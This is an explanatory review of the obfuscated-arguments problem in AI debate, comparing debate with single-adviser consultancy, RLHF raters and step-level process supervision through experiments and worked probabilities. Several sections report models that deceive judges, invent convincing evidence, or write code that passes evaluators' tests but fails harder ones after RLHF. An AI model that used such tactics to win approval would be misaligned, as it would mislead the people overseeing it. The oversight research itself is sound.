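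Barnes and Christiano wrote in 2020 that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough. In 2025 Barnes was less sure of her evidence. She thought it plausible that the honest debaters in the physics experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also thought it plausible that, under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know, her general recipe for constructing obfuscated arguments doesn't work for arbitrary claims. In support of the 2020 claim, she mentioned translation from a language that a model has learned only from untranslated text. The model may know what a sentence means without having any compact, stable argument for it.

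She also described a way to accept some unstable arguments safely. The protocol would have to establish whether the debaters could have found a flaw if there had been one. In the RSA-2048 example, they could have found a flaw in the primality proof, because their mathematical concepts let them judge a proposed lemma quickly, but not in the claims about factors. Li and colleagues end with a similar open question, whether a protocol could get past the ρ^d barrier by using the opponent's ability to solve the same problems as the prover.

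## Debate compared with a single AI adviser

Someone who gives up on debate because of obfuscated arguments still has to get answers from an AI somehow. The simplest alternative is consultancy, in which a single AI advises the judge with no opponent. That AI can still make an obfuscated argument, and the judge then faces the same steps without anyone who might point to the false one.

### The 64 steps with and without an opponent

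Suppose again that an AI defends a false conclusion with 64 steps, one of which is false, and that the judge can check 8 of them perfectly. In consultancy the judge has to pick steps at random, and finds the false one 12.5% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives an everyday example. A language model tells a conference organizer that a schedule has no conflicts, and the organizer picks one of the schedule's J speaker and room requirements at random and checks it against the records. If there is a conflict, the check exposes it with a probability of at least 1/J, whatever the model says. With 64 requirements and one conflict, the organizer would have to check 61 requirements for a 95% chance of finding it.

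Checking that many entries also gives people more chances to reject a sound argument by mistake. If the organizer misreads 2% of correct entries as conflicts, they will reject a good schedule about 15% of the time with 8 checks and about 71% of the time with 61.

An opponent can narrow the judge's search for a flaw, and how much this helps depends on how precisely the opponent can locate it. The table assumes that the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one false step, and accepts it unless a step fails a check.

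| What the opponent can do | Steps left to search | Chance of finding the false step | Chance of a flaw if the checks find nothing | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the false step | 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Narrow it down to 16 steps | 16 | 50% | 33% | 75% |
| Narrow it down to 32 steps | 32 | 25% | 43% | 62.5% |
| Say only that a flaw exists | 64 | 12.5% | 47% | 56% |
| No opponent (consultancy) | 64 | 12.5% | 47% | 56% |

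The 47% is the chance that the argument is unsound, which is 100% minus the 53% chance of a sound argument calculated earlier. The judge has used the whole budget and is about as unsure as before.

An opponent as capable as the one in the first row also helps the judge trust sound arguments, because the judge can check the one step the opponent attacks and accept the other 63. A judge with 8 checks can't trust a single adviser's sound argument as much.

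An opponent who can only guess where the false step is helps the judge very little. Suppose the opponent guesses which half of the argument contains it and is right 60% of the time. If the judge spends all 8 checks on the 32 steps in that half, the chance of finding the false step rises from 12.5% to 15% (0.6 × 8/32). An obfuscated argument reduces the opponent's accuracy to 50%, and then debate and consultancy give the same result.

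### What "there is a flaw somewhere" is worth

An opponent that can't locate the flaw in an argument still knows that the conclusion is false, and it can tell the judge, who doesn't know this. But an opponent that wants to win will make the same claim when the argument is sound.

A statement is evidence only to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to make it if it were false. Suppose a judge starts out thinking that an argument is 50% likely to have a hidden flaw. If opponents claim in every debate that there is one, the probability stays at 50%. If they always made the claim about flawed arguments but about only half of the sound ones, hearing it would raise the probability to 67%, or to 91% if they made it about only a tenth of the sound ones. But as soon as judges gave the claim that much weight, dishonest opponents would gain by making it every time, and it would again provide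 no evidence of a flaw.

By contrast, if a critic is free to agree and gains nothing by objecting, its objection is informative even without a reason. But the judge would be trusting the critic's opinion, and debate was supposed to work with AIs that nobody trusts.

The judge can also learn from what an opponent fails to refute. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) saw signs of this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, which compared debates with consultancies between people. A lone consultant quoted more evidence per round than two debaters combined (402 characters against 362). The researchers guessed that a consultant needs the evidence because its claims are untrustworthy, whereas a debater's claim gains credibility when a well-informed opponent can't refute it.

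This inference is strong when opponents usually find flaws. Suppose half of all arguments are flawed and opponents can locate the flaw in 90% of those. When an opponent names no flaw, the chance that the argument has one falls from 50% to about 9% before the judge has checked anything. If opponents can locate only half of the flaws, it falls to 33%, and if they can't locate any, it stays at 50%. A single adviser never provides this kind of evidence. Obfuscation therefore takes away an advantage that consultancy never had, and a debate judge who understands this ends up no worse off than a consultancy judge.

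A judge who doesn't understand obfuscation can end up worse off in a debate than with a single adviser (a consultancy). A judge who starts out 50% confident in an argument, and has learned from ordinary debates that opponents catch 90% of flaws, will become 91% confident if the opponent doesn't refute it. But if the argument is obfuscated, the opponent's silence isn't evidence that it is correct, and the judge's confidence should have stayed at 50%. In a consultancy, there is no opponent whose silence the judge could misread. This is the only way the same obfuscated argument could do more damage in a debate than in a consultancy, and it depends on the judge's expectations rather than on anything the opponent does. Michael and colleagues found that judges who reported at least 90% confidence were overconfident, but this was true in consultancies as well as debates.

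### An adviser that has to lie half the time

Most experiments compare debate with assigned consultancy, which is easy to beat because the adviser defends the wrong answer half the time. Suppose the adviser is so persuasive that the judge believes it 90% of the time, whichever answer it defends. The judge is then right in 90% of the honest sessions and 10% of the dishonest ones, an average of 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin even if the adviser knows every answer. A judge can't believe both debaters, so the same gullibility does less harm in a debate.

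Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed a fairer baseline in which the AI chooses which answer to defend and is trained to be as convincing as possible. If the best case for the right answer is more convincing than the best case for the wrong one, the AI gets more reward for defending the right answer, even if truthfulness is not one of its goals. After training, people adopt the answer the AI chooses.

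In the 64-step example, a judge with 8 checks always accepts the sound argument and accepts the obfuscated one 87.5% of the time. An AI that only maximizes its chance of acceptance will therefore always choose the sound argument, even though the judge usually accepts both. With 1,024 steps, the sound argument's advantage is below 1 percentage point, and a judge who finds the obfuscated one slightly easier to follow would reverse it.

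If both cases are equally convincing, assigned consultancy still gives the right answer half the time, whereas open consultancy can give the wrong answer every time if the AI prefers it. Roger replies that anyone who knew the cases were equally convincing should decide at random instead of consulting an AI. That is true, but the judge may well not know, because obfuscated arguments are hard to recognize.

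Roger also argued that open consultancy can beat debate. Suppose the case for the right answer is slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's impression of any single argument varies a lot. If the average gap between the two cases is a fifth of the standard deviation of each impression, a judge who compares the two sides in a debate picks the right answer only about 56% of the time. An open consultant who knows the averages but can't predict the noise picks the answer with the more convincing case on average, so it is right every time.

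In this model, seeing two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either is. A commenter on the post objected that this leaves out the point of debate. He said he could write a plausible argument that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who saw only one might accept it, but a judge who saw both would have to compare them. Roger conceded that debate would probably work better for very smart AIs, but thought it an open question at what point, and for which tasks, seeing both arguments starts to matter. It helps less with an obfuscated argument than the √3 example suggests, because the opponent's reply can't show where the argument goes wrong.

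Another commenter, who had worked on the debate experiments, defended the 50/50 assignment as a measurement tool. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing, so the score doesn't measure how well the judge supervised. Making the adviser lie half the time removes this advantage. He did not want anyone to use assigned consultancy in practice, and he pointed out that debate can be open too, since the reward for winning can also teach a debater which answer to choose. Roger agreed. A lead over open consultancy is therefore better evidence about whether to use debate than a lead over assigned consultancy, which shows that an opponent helps a judge who knows nothing about the adviser's honesty.

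### Debates about a text that the judge can't see

Michael and colleagues introduced the consultancy baseline. They hired members of New York University's debate team and gave them hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters, and the judge saw only short quotes, which the software marked as genuine.

Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 assigned consultancies. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for the consultancies. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, debate no longer had an advantage, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

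Michael and colleagues reviewed the sessions that judges got wrong. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge had not managed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had not used important evidence from the story. These are missed flaws, because anyone with the story could have found the passage and quoted it, although the paper describes the consultants as "obfuscating the relevant evidence". The researchers also warned that their debaters may not have found the best dishonest strategies, in which case debate did better than it would have against more skilled dishonest debaters.

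*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stories from the same collection but had language models debate. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time with debate and 78% with assigned consultancy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. For language-model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

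They also made the AIs more persuasive without retraining them. In the main method, a model wrote up to 32 versions of an argument, and a second model, which could not see the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. The judge became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. Khan and colleagues suggested that the models had already learned to argue well for correct answers, so the selection mainly improved their arguments for wrong ones.

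Part of the contrast comes from the design. When consultants are assigned their answers, half of them defend false ones, so if they all become more persuasive, the judge's accuracy must eventually fall to 50%. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that the AI judge in this study was much too easy for consultants to exploit and believed them about 90% of the time. He reported that in a later experiment, with a better calibrated judge and debaters trained by self-play, debate still improved as the debaters became more skilled.

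The flaws were again ones an opponent could point out, and one test shows how much this mattered. When Khan and colleagues took away the quotes and left the experts only their arguments, judges became less accurate in both debate and consultancy, because the experts defending wrong answers could lie more easily. The researchers expected useful forms of debate to need some kind of evidence that the judge can verify, but an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has no passage to quote.

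### When the judge can see the whole problem

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the advantage remains when the judge lacks skill rather than information. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro did most of the arguing, and the judges were models of equal or lower ability.

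Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task. The researchers found this encouraging but considered consultancy a weak baseline, because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with letting judges answer without any help, debate clearly helped when the judge couldn't see a text that the debaters could, and helped little or not at all on the other tasks. One explanation they offered is that developers train and select the judge models mostly for answering questions directly, so judging a debate is unfamiliar to them.

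The open versions are more informative about safety. In open consultancy, judges were just as convinced when the AI had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one, so training on their verdicts could reinforce the AI's errors. Judges in open debate did slightly worse than those in open consultancy when the AI had chosen correctly, and much better when it had not. Which method is more accurate overall therefore depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose it is right on about 90 of 100 questions. If adding an opponent makes the judge reject 4 more correct answers and 3 more wrong ones, the judge makes 1 more mistake in total but accepts 3 fewer wrong answers, which may be better for oversight.

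These questions had known answers, and a strong enough solver could find the error in a wrong solution. Kenton and colleagues did not test debaters who knew that an answer was wrong but couldn't find the error.

The most informative comparison so far is *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026). A strong model wrote a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy with the same solution and no critic, so no model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and the judge could see each problem in full.

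The judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages two scores, one for identifying correct solutions and one for identifying incorrect ones. This penalizes judges who approve everything. If 80% of the solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 80% but a macro-F1 of about 44%.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate (points) | Correct verdicts where the judge did its own checking: consultancy, debate |
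|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

On the three pairings where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Adding a second consultant did not produce the same benefit on the programming tasks, so extra computing power alone doesn't explain the gain there. The size of the gain is less certain, because with a simpler prompt for the first pairing, consultancy did better and debate's lead shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3.

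A single independent criticism helped, but the back-and-forth that people usually picture as debate made no measurable difference to the verdicts. Judges who saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's first statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether rebuttals would be useful in training.

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. With gpt-oss the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and with the smaller Qwen models it was only 0.7 points better. In both pairings the judge also checked solutions for itself less often when it had a critic, and tended to treat the criticism as testimony to summarize. The researchers caution that they tested only five pairings. Because the weak critics and the reduced checking occurred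 in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show which matters more.

### A critic that knows no more than the judge

The same result holds for a critic that only states its opinion. Suppose half of the solutions are correct, the judge and the critic are each right 70% of the time on their own, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right in 49% of cases and both are wrong in 9%. They disagree in the other 42%, where the judge has no reason to favor either opinion and is right half the time. The judge is therefore right in 49% + 21% = 70% of cases, the same as without the critic, but can be more confident when the critic agrees.

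If the critic is right 80% of the time, the judge's best policy is to follow it in every case, which makes the judge right 80% of the time too. So a bare opinion can raise the judge to the critic's level but not above it. Elasky and colleagues observed something close to this on the three pairings that gained from debate, where judges who saw the critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own score.

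The 64-step example works similarly. A critic that narrows the flaw down to 16 steps raises the judge's chance of finding it from 12.5% to 50%, but only if the judge had no idea where to look. If the judge already suspected the same 16 steps, the critic doesn't raise that chance at all.

In the 2026 experiment, the ability to tell that a conclusion was false went together with the ability to offer a specific claim for the judge to check. Obfuscated arguments separate the two. The honest critic is much better than the judge at telling that the conclusion is false, so it would meet the condition on classification, but it can't offer a specific claim to check. The judge has only the critic's word, which might deserve some weight if it came from Elasky and colleagues' critics, since they were free to agree and had not trained against the judge, but deserves none from an opponent trained to win.

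Elasky and colleagues say the concern about obfuscated arguments "does not directly apply" to their experiment because the theory assumes a different structure of argument and particular differences in computing power. A simpler reason is that a critic in their tasks can attack the conclusion directly. It can refute a program by giving an input that produces the wrong output, without knowing which line is at fault, and it can refute a puzzle solution by showing that the proposed rule doesn't fit. It therefore doesn't matter how well the argument for the conclusion hides its flaw. Obfuscation is a problem when the honest side has no such direct test that the judge could follow, as with the physics questions in Barnes and Christiano's experiments.

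### Two advisers who try to agree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) examines whether the AIs should be opponents at all. It uses 620 cases in which two strong models gave different answers to a difficult exam question and exactly one was right. In the debate condition, both models had to defend their original answers for five turns. In the cooperative condition, they looked for the source of their disagreement, and either could switch to the other's answer.

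Judges were right 62.1% of the time after the advisers cooperated, 57.0% after reading independent arguments from two advisers who didn't interact, and 49.2% after debate. Debate therefore did worse here than plain advice from two models. The researchers also compared judges of different strengths for one pair of advisers. Cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the stronger ones. The researchers suggest that strong judges can get useful information from a conflict that only confuses weak ones.

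However, the judges contributed very little to the cooperative result. The advisers nearly always agreed, and the judge then adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always siding with the more accurate adviser of each pair, without any discussion, would have given 64.6%. The method works well if the advisers are honest and the better one usually persuades the other. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are broadly honest, and say that debate and cooperation are similarly vulnerable if the models aren't.

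The wrong answers were ordinary mistakes by models trying to answer correctly, and the experiment measured whether the judge chose the right answer, not whether either adviser found the other's error. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect that cooperation would expose an obfuscated argument. Cooperation might even make such an argument harder for the judge to resist, because once both advisers agree on a false conclusion, neither will tell the judge it is false.

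### Human judges and disputed claims

Many of these judges were language models, and people may use debates differently. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 on factual claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after advice from a single AI, which also tended to raise their confidence whether or not they were right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used 200 debates over a true and a false statement and found that only the human judges benefited. In both studies, one debater defended a claim that the experimenters knew to be false and that the other debater could contradict with facts, so the flaws could be found, even if some were missed.

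*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested human judges on debates in which one debater exploited a cognitive bias. Among judges whose explanations mentioned neither the bias nor a flaw in the reasoning, 104 of 162 (64%) sided with that debater, compared with 9 of 19 (47%) among those who mentioned a flaw in the reasoning. The numbers are too small to prove much, but they fit the idea that people resist a slick argument better when they can see something wrong with it. If so, an obfuscated argument would be harder for human judges to resist, because they couldn't see its flaw.

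### The comparison that is missing

In all of these experiments, the flaws were either ones that a good critic could point out or ordinary errors that nobody had tried to make impossible to find. No experiment has turned up that compares debate with consultancy on obfuscated arguments as Brown-Cohen and colleagues define them, although one may exist. The physics debates of 2020 came closest, but they included no single adviser for comparison, and nobody checked systematically whether other experts could find the flaws.

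Debate's leads of about ten points in the human experiments are therefore evidence that an opponent helps with missed flaws, but they don't show what happens with obfuscated ones. For obfuscated flaws, the arithmetic gives a tie between debate and a single adviser as long as the judge ignores the opponent's failure to find anything. Real judges probably wouldn't ignore it, since an experienced judge has usually been right to take that failure as a good sign.

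## Human raters scoring answers

In a consultancy, a judge decides once whether to believe an AI. RLHF turns many such decisions into training data, so a model can learn to produce more of whatever its raters wrongly approve. No opponent objects to a false argument, just as in a consultancy, and the rater often has only a few minutes to judge an answer.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

Having experts check every answer without a time limit would cost too much, so developers collect verdicts from individual raters who work quickly. A reward model learns to predict these verdicts and scores answers during training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) points out that the reward model inherits the raters' weaknesses.

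In the 64-step example, a rater with 8 checks always approves the sound argument and approves the false one 87.5% of the time. Raters usually compare answers, so suppose one rater sees both arguments and can make 8 checks on each. The rater finds the error in 12.5% of comparisons and has to guess in the rest, so they choose the sound argument about 56% of the time. But raters who find no error may favor the false argument if it reads more smoothly. If they prefer it in more than 57% of those cases, they choose it more often than the sound one overall, and training pushes the model towards it.

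A reward model learns from many ratings, so it could learn even a small difference in approval, but only if it can tell false arguments from the rest. If it can't, and half of the arguments it learns from are false, it will predict about 94% approval for all of them, and the 12.5-point difference won't affect the model being trained. If the reward model recognizes that a conclusion is false, it can learn that raters like such answers slightly less, but with 1,024 steps the difference is only 0.8 points.

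### An answer without an argument

Many raters see an answer with no argument. Suppose a model, asked about the two squirting pipes, replies only that one squirts farther. This reply can't be an obfuscated argument, because it has no steps. An honest critic who knows the conclusion is false also knows which claim is false, since there is only one.

The rater is no better off, though. A rater who didn't know which pipe squirts farther still doesn't know, and a dishonest critic could reject the correct answer in the same words. If the rater asks for reasons, the arguments become long again. Otherwise, the rater has nothing to use the 8 checks on, and one who knows nothing about the subject approves true and false answers equally often. With the 64 steps, the rater had a 12.5% chance of catching the error.

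The exception is an answer that people can test directly. A factor of RSA-2048 needs no supporting argument because anyone can check it by division. Similarly, a rater can test a program by running it. These are solutions to problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) uses this class to describe which problems training on human evaluations can reach.

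Obfuscated arguments seem to limit debate to the complexity class MA, which is NP with a checker who may flip coins. If debate can't overcome them, it covers about the same questions as RLHF in which raters receive a complete written argument and have time to check it. RLHF covers fewer questions when raters see only the answers.

### Training models to convince people

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes models better at misleading people. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered two-choice questions about stories and argued for its answers. The researchers trained it once with a reward model built from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and once with one built from the general preferences of chatbot users. In the other task, they rewarded a model for writing Python programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because people in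 a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

Afterwards, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer with the story in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on test cases of their own. Correctness had barely changed, but approval had risen:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training | Wrong verdicts overall, before and after |
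|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The approval rates for wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after training.

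The trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read and better at passing the tests that evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried, but it passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, against 58.3% for the untrained model's program. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't putting in less effort.

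However, the design had serious problems, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on ICLR Blogposts, a site connected with a machine-learning conference. During training, the code cut each story off after 482 tokens (word fragments), although the stories averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left, so the model usually couldn't learn to answer correctly. The reward models were given none of the story, so they had no way to check whether an answer was right. One of the original researchers replied that judges in earlier debate experiments hadn't seen the whole story either, but those judges had other information to use.

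Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general-preference reward. They used a newer model, had it reason step by step, and gave both it and the reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so the remaining wrong answers might still have become more convincing. They also didn't rerun the programming experiment, but they noticed that its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

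The false-positive rates are therefore poor estimates of what RLHF does when the model and the reward model have the information they need. They are better evidence of what happens when the reward doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, because then the main way for the model to increase its reward is to be more convincing. A reward model that can't distinguish a sound 64-step argument from a false one creates the same incentive, even if no information has been removed.

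### Twenty minutes of research

People who have more than three minutes and can do their own research might catch more errors. In *Confirmation bias*, 106 non-experts judged GPT-4's answers to 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right. For each question, participants gave their own estimate, read the model's answer, researched it online for about twenty minutes without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

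The model was right on 75% of the questions. The participants were right on 74%, so they would have done about as well by agreeing with it every time. Half of them also received research questions that the model had written to help them check its answer, and this half was right on 73%. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

On average, participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. One of them explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer". Failing to find contrary evidence is often only weak support for an answer. In the 64-step example, eight checks that find no error should raise a rater's confidence only from 50% to 53%. Raters who treat a fruitless search as strong evidence will reward obfuscated arguments more than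 they should.

The errors in this study could be found, however. Experts, who knew the correct answers, judged that for every wrong answer at least one of the model's research questions was likely to point a non-expert in the right direction. But on average only 39% of the questions on those answers were that useful, and following them up could take a long time.

### Giving raters a critic

Saunders and colleagues asked people to find flaws in short summaries of a text and gave some of them eight critiques written by a model to help. The writers of some summaries had deliberately made them misleading by planting a flaw that was hard to spot. They recorded the flaw so the researchers could check whether anybody found it. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critiques. The share of their criticisms that the writers considered valid hardly changed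 (73% without help, 71% with it).

The researchers also tested whether models can explain the flaws they detect. They had the same model score each summary for how likely it was to contain a flaw and write a critique of it. For each question, they chose between two summaries twice, once by the model's score and once by how serious a person found the flaw in the model's critique. If the model could explain every flaw it detected, both methods should have chosen about equally good summaries. But choosing by score gave better summaries, and the difference didn't shrink in larger models. The researchers concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate".

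An obfuscated argument would produce an extreme version of this gap, where the model is sure that the conclusion is false but can't write a useful critique. But the gap alone doesn't show that a flaw is impossible to find. It also appeared in a logic puzzle where the model had to set variables to true or false so that every condition on a list held. The flaw in a wrong solution can be found by checking each condition until one fails, but the models weren't good enough at this. For summaries, Saunders and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the model may recognize the style of a writer whose summaries are often flawed. It would then suspect a flaw without knowing what it was, but a careful reader could still find it.

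Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a stronger critic for code, CriticGPT, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors put subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and recorded each one. To make the bugs harder to catch, the researchers asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers, who typically spent about fifty minutes on each program. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more comprehensive reviews than reviewers working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone.

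They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's effect, since the critic had selected the first group of answers. Still, ordinary raters had clearly approved many answers with flaws that a model could point out.

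### Whether the critics would find an obfuscated flaw

It is tempting to read all these results as evidence that RLHF has the same problem as debate. But in each case, somebody could have shown the rater what was wrong:

| Study | What was wrong | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, stories | Wrong answers, often with invented evidence | The relevant passage |
| Wen and colleagues, programs | Programs that failed harder tests | An input that gives the wrong output |
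| *Confirmation bias* | Wrong answers about law, surgery and Lojban | An expert's explanation |
| Saunders and colleagues | Planted flaws in summaries | The writer's own critique |
| McAleese and colleagues | Bugs that contractors had inserted | The contractor's description |

These missed flaws show that raters approve many answers they shouldn't, and that a good critic can reduce the number. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that real bugs can be spread over many lines and hard to locate or explain, and say they haven't investigated such cases. Saunders and colleagues likewise say their approach doesn't address outputs where the model can't put the problem into words.

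The better reason to think RLHF shares the problem is theoretical. Li and colleagues' limit on what a checker can verify with few human judgments also applies to raters, even if they have help from a critic that can't find the flaw. McAleese and colleagues found that critics that make more claims catch more bugs but also report more imaginary ones. A critic that objected to all 64 steps would always flag the false one, but the rater still wouldn't know which step to check.

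Training a better critic for such flaws would also be difficult. McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs because raters could then judge a critique by whether it mentioned a known bug. When they trained critics only on unmodified code, the critics did much worse, probably because raters agreed less about which critiques were good. With an obfuscated argument, nobody has a description of the flaw to check critiques against. If raters later learned that the conclusion was false, they could reward a critic for saying so, but this wouldn't teach the critic to find the flawed step.

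A direct test would need arguments whose conclusions the researchers know to be false, but whose errors experts can't find even with plenty of time. Raters would judge these alongside sound arguments of similar length, with and without a critic. The theory predicts that the critic would help very little. None of the experiments above used this design.

### What RLHF shares with debate and what it lacks

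When nobody can locate the false step, a rater does no worse than a debate judge with the same 8 checks. Both can avoid false conclusions by being stricter, with the same drawback. A rater who approves only arguments they have checked completely will reject the sound 64-step argument along with the false one. The model would then learn to offer arguments of at most 8 steps, even when a true conclusion requires a longer one.

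Stable arguments also help a lone rater. Suppose a conclusion holds only if a majority of 99 papers support it, and the model claims that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, a rater who checks 8 of the 66 at random will find at least one error about 92% of the time. This check works without an opponent, but only if the model has to write out its argument in a form the rater can sample, which ordinary RLHF doesn't require.

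RLHF lacks an opponent with a reason to find the flaws that the rater would miss. Developers can give raters a critic. If they also reward the critic for objections that people find valid, and the model for answers that survive those objections, they have more or less built a short debate. That would catch many flaws that raters would otherwise miss, but obfuscated arguments would get past it as they get past debate.

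## Checking every step of the reasoning

A rater who can check only 8 of 64 steps will usually miss a single false one. In principle, process supervision solves this problem by scoring every step. People label the steps of many sample solutions, and a process reward model learns to predict their labels. Developers then use this model to score the steps of new solutions and reward the model that wrote them.

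### Labels for single steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) is an early study of the method. It defines a significant error as a step where the reasoning is incorrect, or after which nobody can reach the correct solution without revising that step. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes how annotators apply this definition. They read the question, a reference solution and the model's solution, and mark the first significant error. The steps before that error count as correct and the rest as incorrect.

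A year later, Lightman and colleagues (2023) did this on a much larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. That is about 11 steps per solution, which a person can easily read in full. Labelers could mark a step as neutral, so the researchers could decide later how to treat ambiguous steps. Solutions with obvious errors gave less useful feedback. The researchers kept retraining the reward model on the newest labels as labeling continued.

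People want such labels to produce more correct final answers and reasoning without mistakes. Uesato and colleagues measure mistakes in the reasoning as "trace error". Their results suggest that rewarding final answers takes fewer labels if one only wants correct answers, but that low trace error requires feedback on the steps or something close to it. A model can quite easily get the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) collects olympiad problems where a model reached the right answer by guessing or by mishandling an inequality.

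Only the second aim matters for obfuscated arguments, because the problem arises when people can't check the conclusion. A higher score on a mathematics benchmark with known answers is therefore weak evidence that step labels help here. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), developers of AI agents often have to estimate whether an action was right from how the task turned out. They can't get step labels this way when nobody can tell how the task turned out.

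### Reading the whole argument

A person who judges every step correctly will find the false one, even though neither AI knew where it was. The coin-flip construction hides the false claim only from someone who needs a hint about where to look.

Reading most of the argument isn't enough, though. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one wrong assertion can make a proof unsound while the rest stays locally valid, with no visible sign of the problem. If an argument has 64 steps and only one is false, a reader who skips that step will find 63 valid inferences and miss the error.

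Each step also has to be small enough for a person to judge. "RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X" is a single step, but no labeler could say whether it is true. A strict labeler would mark it as unjustified and ask for support, which the dishonest side can't provide. The honest side could support its claim by writing out the primality proof, given enough pages. Process supervision therefore handles this example correctly, because labelers reject anything the author hasn't spelled out.

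Checking every step requires somebody to spell everything out and somebody to read it. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that building a test set for step checkers took over 500 hours of human labor. The set contains 200 proofs answering competition problems, so that is at least two and a half hours per proof. Checking the 970,299 claims at the bottom of the three-level argument would take about 16,000 hours at one minute per claim, or roughly eight years of full-time work.

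The model's own reasoning may be far shorter than that. But if it settles a question quickly with concepts that people don't share, somebody still has to write and read the long version.

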